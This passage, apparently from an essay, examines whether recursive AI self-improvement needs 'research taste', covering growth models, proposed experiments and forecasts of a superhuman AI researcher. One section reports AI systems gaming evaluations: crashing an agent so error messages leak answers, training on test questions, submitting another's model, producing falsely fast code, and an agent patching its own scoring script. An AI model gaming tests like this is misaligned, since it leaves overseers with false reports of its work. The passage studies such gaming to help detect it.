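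Even a limited speedup can matter. A laboratory working at 3.3 times its old speed does five years' work in 18 months, and that work may produce an AI system with good research taste. In that case, AI would have needed taste to continue the process but not to start it. Actual speedups are harder to measure, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a METR estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models recently improved as much in one year as they previously had in two, mostly because of AI.

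How much further implementation can go depends on what AI research consists of. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggests that it is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Now and then someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, but most of the time researchers take a working system, make part of it bigger, fix what breaks and scale up again. They also run many variations of old experiments. Intuition helps them choose what to vary, but AI can automate that choice as well.

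Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but he wrote that it "may not need to" in order to automate its own development. He considered it a safe bet that fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than AI with original insights would. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up the training code for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

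Clark sees a 60% or greater chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He also expects models to become more creative if current trends continue, so his forecast does not rest on uncreative AI alone. His account of the field's history is also open to question, because big ideas may be rare and still account for most of the progress, as Josephson's estimate of the transformer's contribution suggests. A laboratory that only scaled, debugged and tuned might do very well for some years and then run out of things to fix.

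Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is less certain about the size of the effect. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he imagines a laboratory where 800 researchers look for efficiency gains within existing methods and 200 investigate new ones. His baseline is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that a single laboratory makes its training about four times as efficient every year.

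With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, the yearly gain might rise from a factor of 4 to a factor of 40, but Ball thinks this unlikely. People may already have been finding most of the practical gains, so the factor might rise only to 8, or even just to 4.8. At worst, AI would find the same gains sooner and then have none left to find. Factors of 8 and 4.8 also represent smaller speedups than they appear to, because yearly gains compound. A laboratory working twice as fast would reach a factor of 16, and one that reached 8 would be working only 1.5 times as fast.

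### People who go on choosing

Ball agrees that models often fail to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but he questions whether they need to. A brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more of his own ideas than he can now. Under this third argument, the supply reading still holds, with people providing the taste. But the argument counts against the practical reading, because it implies that AI's own lack of taste need not hold research back.

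Autoresearch is a small example. For its second round, Karpathy added an instruction to look at the winning ideas from the speed contest that METR later analysed. He said on Hacker News that the agent again did a lot of tuning but also tried new model architectures, some of which worked, and the training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. The agent tried more than tuning because someone who knew where to look had given it a one-sentence instruction.

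In a more ambitious case that Clark describes, an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to pursue on an AI safety problem, and the agents devised methods that beat the company's baseline. But the experiment was small, and the methods did not carry over to a model that Anthropic offers to customers.

The number of experiments a few people can oversee depends partly on how well the verifier filters the results. Suppose that 500 researchers can each assess four results a day, or 2,000 in all. If the verifier passes one experiment in 35, as it did for autoresearch, they can oversee 70,000 experiments a day, compared with 2,000 without a verifier. If AI ran 700,000 experiments a day with the same pass rate, the researchers would have to ignore nine-tenths of the promising results or let AI judge them.

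*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically. The model covers the whole development process, including the people, rather than a single AI system. It defines "operational closure" as the fraction of a possible gain in research productivity that feeds back into the next round. Closure can be high even when people still do a substantial part of the work, as long as they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. The model also includes the delay before an improvement pays off, so slow human review could hold back self-improvement even if every decision were right.

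Review has been slow in practice. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers, who use AI to write more than 80% of their code, still had to check it line by line. Better verifiers may do much of that checking for them. Deciding which projects get chips may be harder to hand over because, as Ball points out, laboratories settle it through bureaucracy and internal politics. A committee that must approve every large run is a much more serious bottleneck than a person who sets one direction a month for a thousand agents.

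### Who chooses the score

The main objection applies most directly to search. A search loop improves whatever its score measures, and someone has to choose the score. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that "optimizers have no taste" and that a human picked the problem and built the judge for every successful loop. On this view, search still requires taste, but at an earlier stage.

Besides wasting effort, a badly chosen score can reward cheating. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a test in which AI systems had a day to build an agent that could solve certain problems. One system built an agent that crashed on purpose so that the error messages revealed the answers, and then submitted those answers. In another test, systems had to train a small language model. Some trained it on the test questions, and others handed in a model that someone else had already trained.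 The same source reports that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly.

Even without cheating, a score can reward the wrong thing. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a five-minute training run might favour changes that help early in training but hurt later. Karpathy's check on a larger model was a sensible response, but he had to come up with it himself.

One reply is that hidden tests can catch much of this. In AIDE², agents never see the scores that decide which version survives, so they cannot tune their work to those scores. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on writing fast routines for AI chips, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. They counted a case as cheating if a routine looked fast on its own but lost most of its advantage, or crashed, inside a real training program. The starting agent cheated in 55% of cases and the final agent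 in 32%. This is a real improvement that nobody had asked for, but a loop that rewards a false gain nearly a third of the time would still need close supervision.

A more ambitious reply is that search can also find better scores. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method meant to get self-improving agents past the limit of a fixed test. Once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, its progress slows or stops. If the tests can improve too, people do not have to write a new one each time an agent reaches that limit.

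A search over tests needs a way to tell which test is better, and sometimes one exists. Suppose a laboratory has records of 50 large training runs and wants a small test that predicts how a new design will perform at full size. AI could propose 1,000 such tests, score each by how well it would have ranked the 50 runs, and keep the best. That would automate a judgement that now takes a good deal of experimental taste. The laboratory would still have chosen performance in those large runs as the thing to predict, and past runs might be a poor guide to a design unlike any of them.

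On this reply, people have to supply less taste but still some, so the supply reading survives in a weaker form. Developers of these loops still choose their targets carefully. The company Recursive writes in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that it chose its benchmarks partly because they had clear metrics and evaluators it could harden against cheating. *MetaRSI / RSI2* finds that the form of verification, rather than the subject, limits self-improving systems, and that even most of those tested on scientific problems work towards an answer key or a numerical target.

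How much direction a self-improvement loop needs depends largely on how long a chosen target stays useful. "Train a model of the same ability for less money" has been a good goal for years and may remain one for many more, and a loop that pursued it would need very little further direction. If progress instead depends on noticing that the field has been measuring the wrong thing, someone will have to keep choosing new targets, and the loop can progress only as fast as they choose them.

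## What observations would tell the two views apart

If an AI system with good research taste improves itself, that shows only that the two are compatible. The same system might have done almost as well with random choices and more chips. Testing whether taste is necessary requires studying systems that lack it, and their failures are hard to interpret. Such a system might stall because it lacks taste, because compute is scarce (the obstacle that Forethought examined), or because it has outgrown a fixed test (the problem that the University of Cambridge researchers set out to solve).

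The historical record does not separate these causes, because laboratories added chips and people at the same time. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They think forecasters would now learn more from experiments than from further statistics. One experiment they suggest is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each discovers.

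People can also explain away results they did not expect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, describes this problem. Someone who expects fast progress can treat any bottleneck as a software problem that will soon go away, while someone who expects a plateau can say that the tasks AI has automated so far were the easy ones. It therefore helps to agree beforehand on what would count against each claim.

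### What would count against each reading

| Reading of "necessary" | Would refute it | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: no loop can sustain itself unless the AI has taste | A loop that chooses at random keeps speeding up for several generations, with constant chips and staff | The loop stalls at the same level with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute, then restarts when it gets better choices |
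| Practical: without taste, the loop stalls early or is too slow to matter | Weak choices keep pace with expert ones, round after round, for a few times the compute | The extra compute that weak choices need keeps growing, say from 3 times to 10 to 40 |
| Supply: someone or something must supply taste | Progress continues although neither AI nor people exercise any judgement, even about the target | Progress stops when nobody supplies taste, and resumes when either people or a capable AI supply it |

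Stalled loops could not prove the strict reading, however many there were, because the next one might succeed with more compute. A counterexample should come from a loop that makes its choices at random, so that nobody can attribute its success to having just enough taste.

The supply reading is the hardest to refute, because someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Researchers could draw a loop's targets at random from a large pool of measurable quantities, such as speed, memory use or error on some dataset, and have outsiders check whether the resulting models were better at unrelated tasks. But a defender could say that the people who compiled the pool had supplied the taste. To be testable, the supply reading needs a limit on how remote a human choice can be and still count as supplying taste.

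### Changing who chooses the experiments

The simplest test keeps the coding agent the same and changes only who directs it. Researchers could take 20 problems and allow 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. On every problem, a human expert, a strong AI model, a weak AI model and a program that picks at random from a shared list of possible experiments take turns directing the agent. Nobody tells the agent who is directing it. After several attempts with each director, the researchers compare how much compute each one needed to reach a preset score.

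Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* is close to this design, but its zero-taste baseline is a single weak solution rather than a chooser that repeatedly picks at random. A random chooser matters because human direction can help for reasons other than taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes the Anthropic experiment that Clark cited, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents that were each assigned a different starting direction improved faster and finished higher than nine without directions, which soon converged on a few ideas. Good human judgement may explain the difference, but nine different directions chosen at random would also have kept the agents apart, and the experiment had no group with random directions.

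A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found that starting from human ideas did not improve AI agents' results. Some teams of agents started from one of 30 ideas collected from 28 safety researchers, and others chose their own direction. This is decent evidence that agents don't need a person's starting idea when the goal is to raise known benchmark scores. But the study doesn't test whether they need taste, because both groups read the same human literature and could use their own judgement after the start.

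### Replacing judgement with compute

A loop that chooses badly may just need more attempts, and an experiment could measure how many more by comparing three versions of the loop. In the first two, a strong model proposes ten changes to a training program at every step. The model picks which change to try in the first version, and the pick is random in the second. In the third, a simple program makes random edits without any model. Researchers would run each version with 1, 10 and 100 times a base amount of compute. If random picks need ten times the compute to reach the same score, the model's choices had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

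Researchers should then let each version build on its own results and measure the factor again. If the factor stays at ten, a laboratory whose compute grew as fast as OpenAI's spending would make up the difference in less than two years. If it triples every round, no laboratory could add compute fast enough to make up the difference for long.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) gives an example of such a measurement. It compares ways of finding codes that protect quantum information, using a score that a computer can calculate exactly. Giving random search ten times the budget multiplied its score by only 1.7, to 299. A genetic algorithm, which recombines its best designs so far and uses no language model, reached 1,037. If each further tenfold increase in budget also multiplied the score by 1.7, random search would need over 200 times as much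 compute again to catch up.

A mechanical rule for reusing good designs was enough to produce that factor of 200, so the factor does not measure the value of taste. The genetic algorithm even beat a search guided by a language model, which scored 704 after 213,000 evaluations compared with the algorithm's 14,000. According to the paper, this comparison supports only weak conclusions, partly because the budgets did not match and partly because the language model was working from an inflated measure of success. Still, a fair test of taste needs a blind loop that reuses what worked, as well as one that guesses afresh each time.

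Poor memory can also be mistaken for poor taste. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines that coding agents add during an evolutionary search are exact copies of lines they deleted earlier. This repetition might look like poor judgement, even though giving the agents a list of their past failures would fix it.

Random sampling from a language model doesn't remove taste from the test either. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per problem having a model write independent programs for nine mathematical problems, and kept the best program for each. This matched or beat an elaborate evolutionary system on four of the nine. A variant that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs matched or beat the system on six. The evolutionary system's rules for choosing which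 programs to build on added little here, but every program came from a model that already knew a lot of mathematics.

### Taking people out of a working team

Benchmarks leave out much of what research directors do, so the most realistic test would take place inside an AI company. The company could find 12 comparable teams and pick six at random. For three months, AI agents instead of people would choose those six teams' problems, rank their experiments, comment on their results and decide how to spend each team's usual compute. People would still repair hardware and could stop a dangerous run. The other six teams would work as before.

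The company would have to be strict about what it counted as direction. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu describes setups in which people review every change, audit only the outcomes, or are absent. People who audit only the outcomes are still steering the agents if they give them feedback.

Scores at the end of the three months would be a poor measure of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers take a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change really improved a model. So the company might wait six months, then have judges retest every change in larger training runs without knowing which team made it. It could also use some of the 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which include staff surveys and records of the research process. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to human-designed and AI-designed experiments, and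 tracking whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do.

The six teams would start with human ideas and half-finished projects, so good progress in the first month would be weak evidence. If people had been supplying taste that the agents lacked, progress should slow as these ran out, but three months may be too short to see that.

### Following the generations

None of these experiments directly measures whether improvement speeds itself up. To measure that, researchers could save the agent from each of five generations and have each one improve the same starting program, using the same language model and budget. If each generation improves the program more than the one before, the agents are getting better at making improvements. The common starting point matters because a later generation working on its own, already improved code would have less left to gain.

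*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a compact version of this design. An AI model rewrites the instructions for improving a robot-control agent, tries them in two runs from the same starting agent, and compares the resulting agents. Each run lasts only two generations because longer runs level off, which hides the difference between good and mediocre methods.

Noise left the "ignition test" inconclusive, and Srikanth and colleagues considered a definitive version too expensive. Suppose scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, and each generation is really 0.01 better than the last. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would need about 16 runs per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two generations. Five generations would take 80 runs, each lasting around four days at the pace of AIDE².

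One bad generation should not end the test either. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some ancestors of the best agent performed worse than their own parents.

Even clear acceleration would not refute the strict reading if the agents had acquired taste during the process, as AIDE² may have begun to do. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure each generation's taste separately or make the loop choose at random throughout.

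### Other explanations for a result

More compute can be mistaken for better taste, since a later generation may run more experiments, think for longer or switch to a newer language model. Srikanth and colleagues limit this with a fixed budget that has to cover both the agent's thinking and running its code.

A loop that seems to run by itself can still depend on human choices. Gideoni and colleagues ran the same evolutionary system on a circle-packing problem with and without expert hints in the prompt. It found the best known arrangement in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, automated searches had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem in a better form, every method they tried reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Anyone who claims that a loop worked without taste should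 therefore list every human choice in its prompt, starting code, permitted changes and score.

Problems that are easy to check give an advantage to AI systems that are bad at choosing what to try, because they can try something and look at the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two AI models became about half as efficient, though that is too few tasks to be sure of the effect. Each of the four tests should therefore include some problems where the score comes late or stays hidden.

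Agents may also change how they are graded, sometimes for good reason. One of AIDE²'s scoring scripts crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. The patch was sensible, but such a change can raise a score without any improvement in research skill. A fair comparison would require rescoring earlier generations with the same patch.

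### How far one result should move someone

Consider someone who starts at even odds on the practical reading. A laboratory runs a loop with random choices on ten times the usual compute, and the loop stalls. All the figures that follow are illustrative. If the practical reading is true, the chance of a stall is 90%. If it is false, the chance is still 50%, because the verifier may be bad or the compute too scarce. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

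(1 : 1) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 1.8 : 1

The probability that the practical reading is true rises from 50% to about 64%, a modest change for an expensive experiment. If the loop had kept going, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.5, lowering the probability to about 17%. Success without taste is stronger evidence than failure because it has fewer other explanations.

A control would make failure more informative. Suppose the laboratory also runs the loop with experts making the choices, and that version does not stall. Then the verifier and compute must have been good enough for progress. If that lowers the chance of a stall from 50% to 20% in the case where taste is not needed, the likelihood ratio becomes 4.5 and the probability that taste is needed rises to about 82%.

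Someone who is about 50% confident in either view should stay there after watching a system with excellent taste improve itself, because that result is roughly as likely under both views. No result would change the confidence of someone who can explain every outcome equally well, as both camps at the workshop could. Writing down the 90% and the 50% before the experiment makes it harder to explain any outcome equally well afterwards.

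## What growth models say about taste

Forecasters have tried to settle the dispute over taste by reducing it to a few numbers, chiefly how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much AI's taste improves as AI itself improves, and how far extra coding can make up for a shortage of chips. Their equations come from economics. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. AI research may be different because its product can do research, and forecasters use the models to estimate whether that is enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

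### From code to better algorithms

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its AI Futures Model, divides the future into three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The same equations cover all three stages and form a loop.

The loop begins with coding labour. The model splits coding into many tasks, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Any task that AI can't do holds back the rest. If AI did half of the tasks instantly and all the human coders moved to the other half, coding output would rise about 2.8-fold. Coders also work less efficiently as their number grows, so the model by default takes the square root of coding labour, which reduces the 2.8-fold rise to a speed-up of about 1.7.

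Coding labour and experimental compute combine into experiment throughput, roughly the number of experiments the laboratory completes. More of one can partly make up for less of the other, but even unlimited coding would raise throughput only to a ceiling. The forecasters are very unsure where that ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding runs from 2 to 201 times. Automating all coding would change fairly little at the low end of that range, while at the high end it could speed up research greatly before compute became the limit.

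In the model, research effort is throughput multiplied by taste. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7. AI's taste is on the same scale and rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so an AI three times as far above the median as the best researcher in a thousand would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. A survey of 12 people gives some support for a constant factor within the human range. Using the same factor beyond that range is an extrapolation, although the model eventually imposes a limit.

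Research effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute. That lets AI do more of the coding and gives it better taste, and the loop starts again. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time a laboratory needs to train a new AI system with its improved algorithms, which makes the very fastest outcomes less likely.

### When taste can sustain growth by itself

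A taste-only singularity is ever faster progress driven by gains in research taste alone. To see when it can happen, suppose that a laboratory's chips and experiment throughput stay constant. Let *m* be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its taste becomes 2^*m* times as good, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research effort to arrive in the same time. Therefore:

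new growth rate = old growth rate × 2^(*m* − β)

If *m* is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *m* is smaller, each takes longer. The following cases all set β at 1 and start with a doubling that takes a year:

| *m* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | just under 6 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | about 20 years |
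| 0 (taste never improves) | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. The laboratory with an *m* of 1.2 completes them more than three times as fast as the one with 0.8, but after two doublings it is only about three months ahead. It would therefore be hard to tell in the first couple of years which laboratory was heading for a singularity.

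The third laboratory needs 1,023 years because only its algorithms improve. This figure shows how much progress in the model depends on taste, or on some other growing input, to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. It is not a forecast for AI without taste, because real laboratories also keep buying chips.

With Eli Lifland's parameters from December 2025, *m* exceeded β in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling of AI's uplift to research would have taken 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving, which puts *m* at about four-fifths of β by the arithmetic above. In 17% of simulations, doublings sped up at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 30% less time than the one before.

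With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, the figure was 51%. The 38% and 51% figures reflect different people's guesses, so the rise is not a trend. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves was 3, and Lifland's was 2.3. They agreed that the best researchers have about four times the taste of the median researcher. Kokotajlo's *m* is therefore about 30% higher than Lifland's, which is enough to move many simulations across the threshold.

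The model can produce fast progress without a taste-only singularity. The median simulation from December 2025 has no such singularity, but AI still advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) in about five years, because the laboratory keeps adding compute and coding keeps helping a little. So in this model, the strict reading of "necessary" concerns only whether AI can keep accelerating without outside help.

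### Averaging over the staff

The model calculates a company's taste as the average across everyone who chooses experiments, with AI taking over from each person whose taste is worse than its own. With the December figures, AI that matched the median researcher would raise this average by only about 12%, because it would replace only the weaker half of the staff. Once AI surpassed the best researchers, it would replace everyone, and the company's taste would equal the AI's.

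Critics object that average taste understates the influence of the people who set the direction. Suppose that 3 of a company's 1,000 researchers have 3.7 times the median taste and the other 997 are at the median. The three raise the company's average by less than 1%. But if they decide what the other 997 work on, the taste that guides the company's research may be much closer to 3.7 times the median than to the median itself.

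The model's developers accept that a plain average may be wrong and had meant to replace it, but ran out of time. A proper replacement would be complicated because the model would have to track how much compute each person or AI system controls. The model also doesn't account for how human and AI taste might complement each other.

This criticism matters most for the period before AI matches the best people. If a few excellent researchers already steer the whole company, an AI system with average taste would barely improve the choice of direction, and the middle stage should go more slowly than the model predicts. The criticism also supports the view that people can supply the taste, since it implies that a handful of them could direct a large amount of automated work. It does not affect the condition that *m* must exceed β, because that applies only once AI makes all the choices.

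### A threshold without taste

Cunningham and colleagues leave taste to future work and ask more generally how much AI has to help with research. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Progress is self-sustaining if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

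The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the people and chips behind it. Efficiency and these inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm), AI gains about 6.5 ECI points. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%, for every point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so a laboratory that switched to it from Opus 4.7 would have to become about 15% more productive.

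Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the natural log of the uplift from AI has actually risen by about 0.09 per point of model score, which is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. The average increase per point is therefore ln 4 / 16, or 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average is probably even lower.

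An average over 16 points may still be a poor estimate of the effect at the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to have grown, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the figures that Cunningham and colleagues list include tenfold and 2.5-fold. If the tenfold figure were right and inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.073, below the estimate of 0.09. With the 2.5-fold figure, the threshold would rise to 0.18. Faster growth in inputs would also raise it, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going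 to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows what laboratories ought to measure, but it can't yet establish whether they are above or below the threshold.

This condition has the same form as the one for a taste-only singularity. A return to research of 1 corresponds to a β of 1, and the product of the other two quantities measures how much research effort grows when algorithms improve. If only taste raises research effort, that product is *m*.

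### Putting a measured taste into both models

The taste parameters in these forecasts were expert guesses until Jaffe and Sherburn replaced them with a measurement. On *TasteVal*, AI's compute multiplier (the experimental compute a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount AI needs) has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025. Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points.

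Putting 4.6 into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. Lifland had already raised his taste estimates after seeing early results from the benchmark, and those results also influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo left his unchanged, so using his parameters avoids counting the same evidence twice.

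In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a doubling every 4.6 points means that each point raises the effective supply of experimental compute by ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151. That is just short of the 0.154 needed, so taste would not quite sustain the loop even if a laboratory spent its whole research budget on experiments. AI researchers also become more useful in other ways as they improve, and Cunningham and colleagues put this effect, γ, at between 0.15 and 0.3 per point. Adding the two effects, each weighted by its share of research spending, gives:

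γ × share spent on AI researchers + 0.151 × share spent on experiments > 0.154

If γ is 0.25, a fully automated laboratory that spends half its budget on AI researchers and half on experiments has a total of 0.20, and the loop sustains itself. If the budget is instead split equally among people, AI researchers and experiments, the total is 0.13 and the loop dies out. The share spent on people adds nothing to the total because people do not improve when the AI does.

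This is why the result depends on full automation. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if a third of spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only for values of γ in the upper half of the range, and not for any value in the range if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Existing laboratories probably spend more than that on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

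The 0.151 estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which gives values from 0.22 down to 0.08. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations and assume, among other things, that taste improves as fast in real laboratories as on small tasks with quick scores.

The most doubtful assumption behind the 88% estimate is that problem selection, which the benchmark does not measure, improves as quickly as experimental taste. If the two contribute equally to taste and problem selection does not improve at all, taste as a whole would double every 9.2 points, slower than Kokotajlo had assumed before seeing any data. The chance of a taste-only singularity should then fall below 51% rather than rise to 88%.

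The two models also differ on how much taste would be enough. In the AI Futures Model, a doubling every 8 points gives roughly even odds. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, taste would have to double every 4.5 points to sustain the loop alone. This is partly because the AI Futures Model multiplies all research effort by taste, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's addition to the other model applies it only to the experiments. The AI Futures Model also assumes that ideas get harder to find only slowly, an estimate the AI Futures Project describes as fairly aggressive. Better measurements of taste would not resolve either difference.

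### Growth with taste held fixed

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion is about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. It leaves more room for growth without better taste, because better software can increase the number of AI researchers. In the simplest version, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1. The rough figure from Cunningham and colleagues is exactly 1, while tenfold yearly progress in algorithms would imply 2.1.

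A later model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden goes further and converts every gain in AI's ability into an equivalent number of extra workers. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project objects that extra workers are a much less natural unit than taste. The disagreement is partly about whether enough ordinary researchers can do the work of an excellent one. Perhaps they can where a verifier can sort through their attempts. But extra researchers have to share the same chips, and an excellent researcher needs fewer experiments.

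In the AI Futures Model, better coding can accelerate progress for a while even if taste stays fixed. It can't sustain that acceleration on a constant supply of chips, because throughput eventually reaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. The temporary acceleration could still be very large if the ceiling is near 201 rather than 2.

Cunningham and colleagues' model allows self-sustaining growth with fixed taste if the laboratory spends enough of its research budget on AI researchers. The required share is just over half if γ is 0.3 and 77% if it is 0.2. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget is slightly too little. These figures assume that γ doesn't include any effect of taste, which is hard to guarantee because a more capable AI researcher probably also chooses better experiments.

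A loop without taste fares worse in Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's 2026 apple-picking model, where AI working alone soon runs into diminishing returns. Shallow optimisation, such as tuning settings, captures the easy gains, but deeper optimisation needs new ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible improvements left, each worth 5%, and AI can find only the 70 shallow ones. It might find them ten times as fast as people would, but unless it learned to find the rest, progress would stop after a roughly 30-fold gain rather than sustain itself.

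Jaffe and Sherburn found some support for this. They classified 540 of the AI systems' solutions on *TasteVal*, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for growth to stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it by only 50%. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If so, taste may be scarcest in the part of the work that limits overall progress.

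Better taste would not remove every limit either. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which an improved algorithm helps only when the laboratory has enough training compute to use it. In that case, an AI system with superb taste could find a hundred such improvements in a week, but its successors would not improve until the laboratory got more chips.

### The forecast of November 2026

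On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given a figure that high less than a 4% chance.

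All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste linearly gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. Other simple extrapolations, such as one based on how much staff say AI helps them, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. In the median simulation, AI had the taste of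 a median human researcher in September 2026.

That last method relies on a small and unusual group of simulations, because few of the August simulations reached 1.7 by November. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong. The 51% and 88% figures come from the same August parameters, so they also deserve less trust, although this evidence suggests that the August model underestimated the pace of progress.

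One of the two objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, not about what happens afterwards. Someone who thinks AI will struggle to get data from other fields therefore has no reason to change their mind about when it will beat experts at everything. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast, but it does little to weaken the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

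The other objection is that growth in experimental compute probably explains part of the acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, more chips and better taste both raise research effort, so a laboratory that quickly added chips could speed up without any improvement in its AI's taste. If that happened at Anthropic, the 1.7 figure is too high, and keeping only the simulations that match it would select those in which AI improves too fast.

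## Measuring taste by the results of experiments

When a laboratory makes faster progress, it may have better judgement or just more chips, and its record seldom shows which. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* (published October 2026) to separate the two. *TasteVal* gives every researcher, human or AI, the same chip for the same number of hours and the same AI system to write the code, so anyone who does better has probably chosen better experiments or drawn better conclusions from them.

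### Eight problems and one chip

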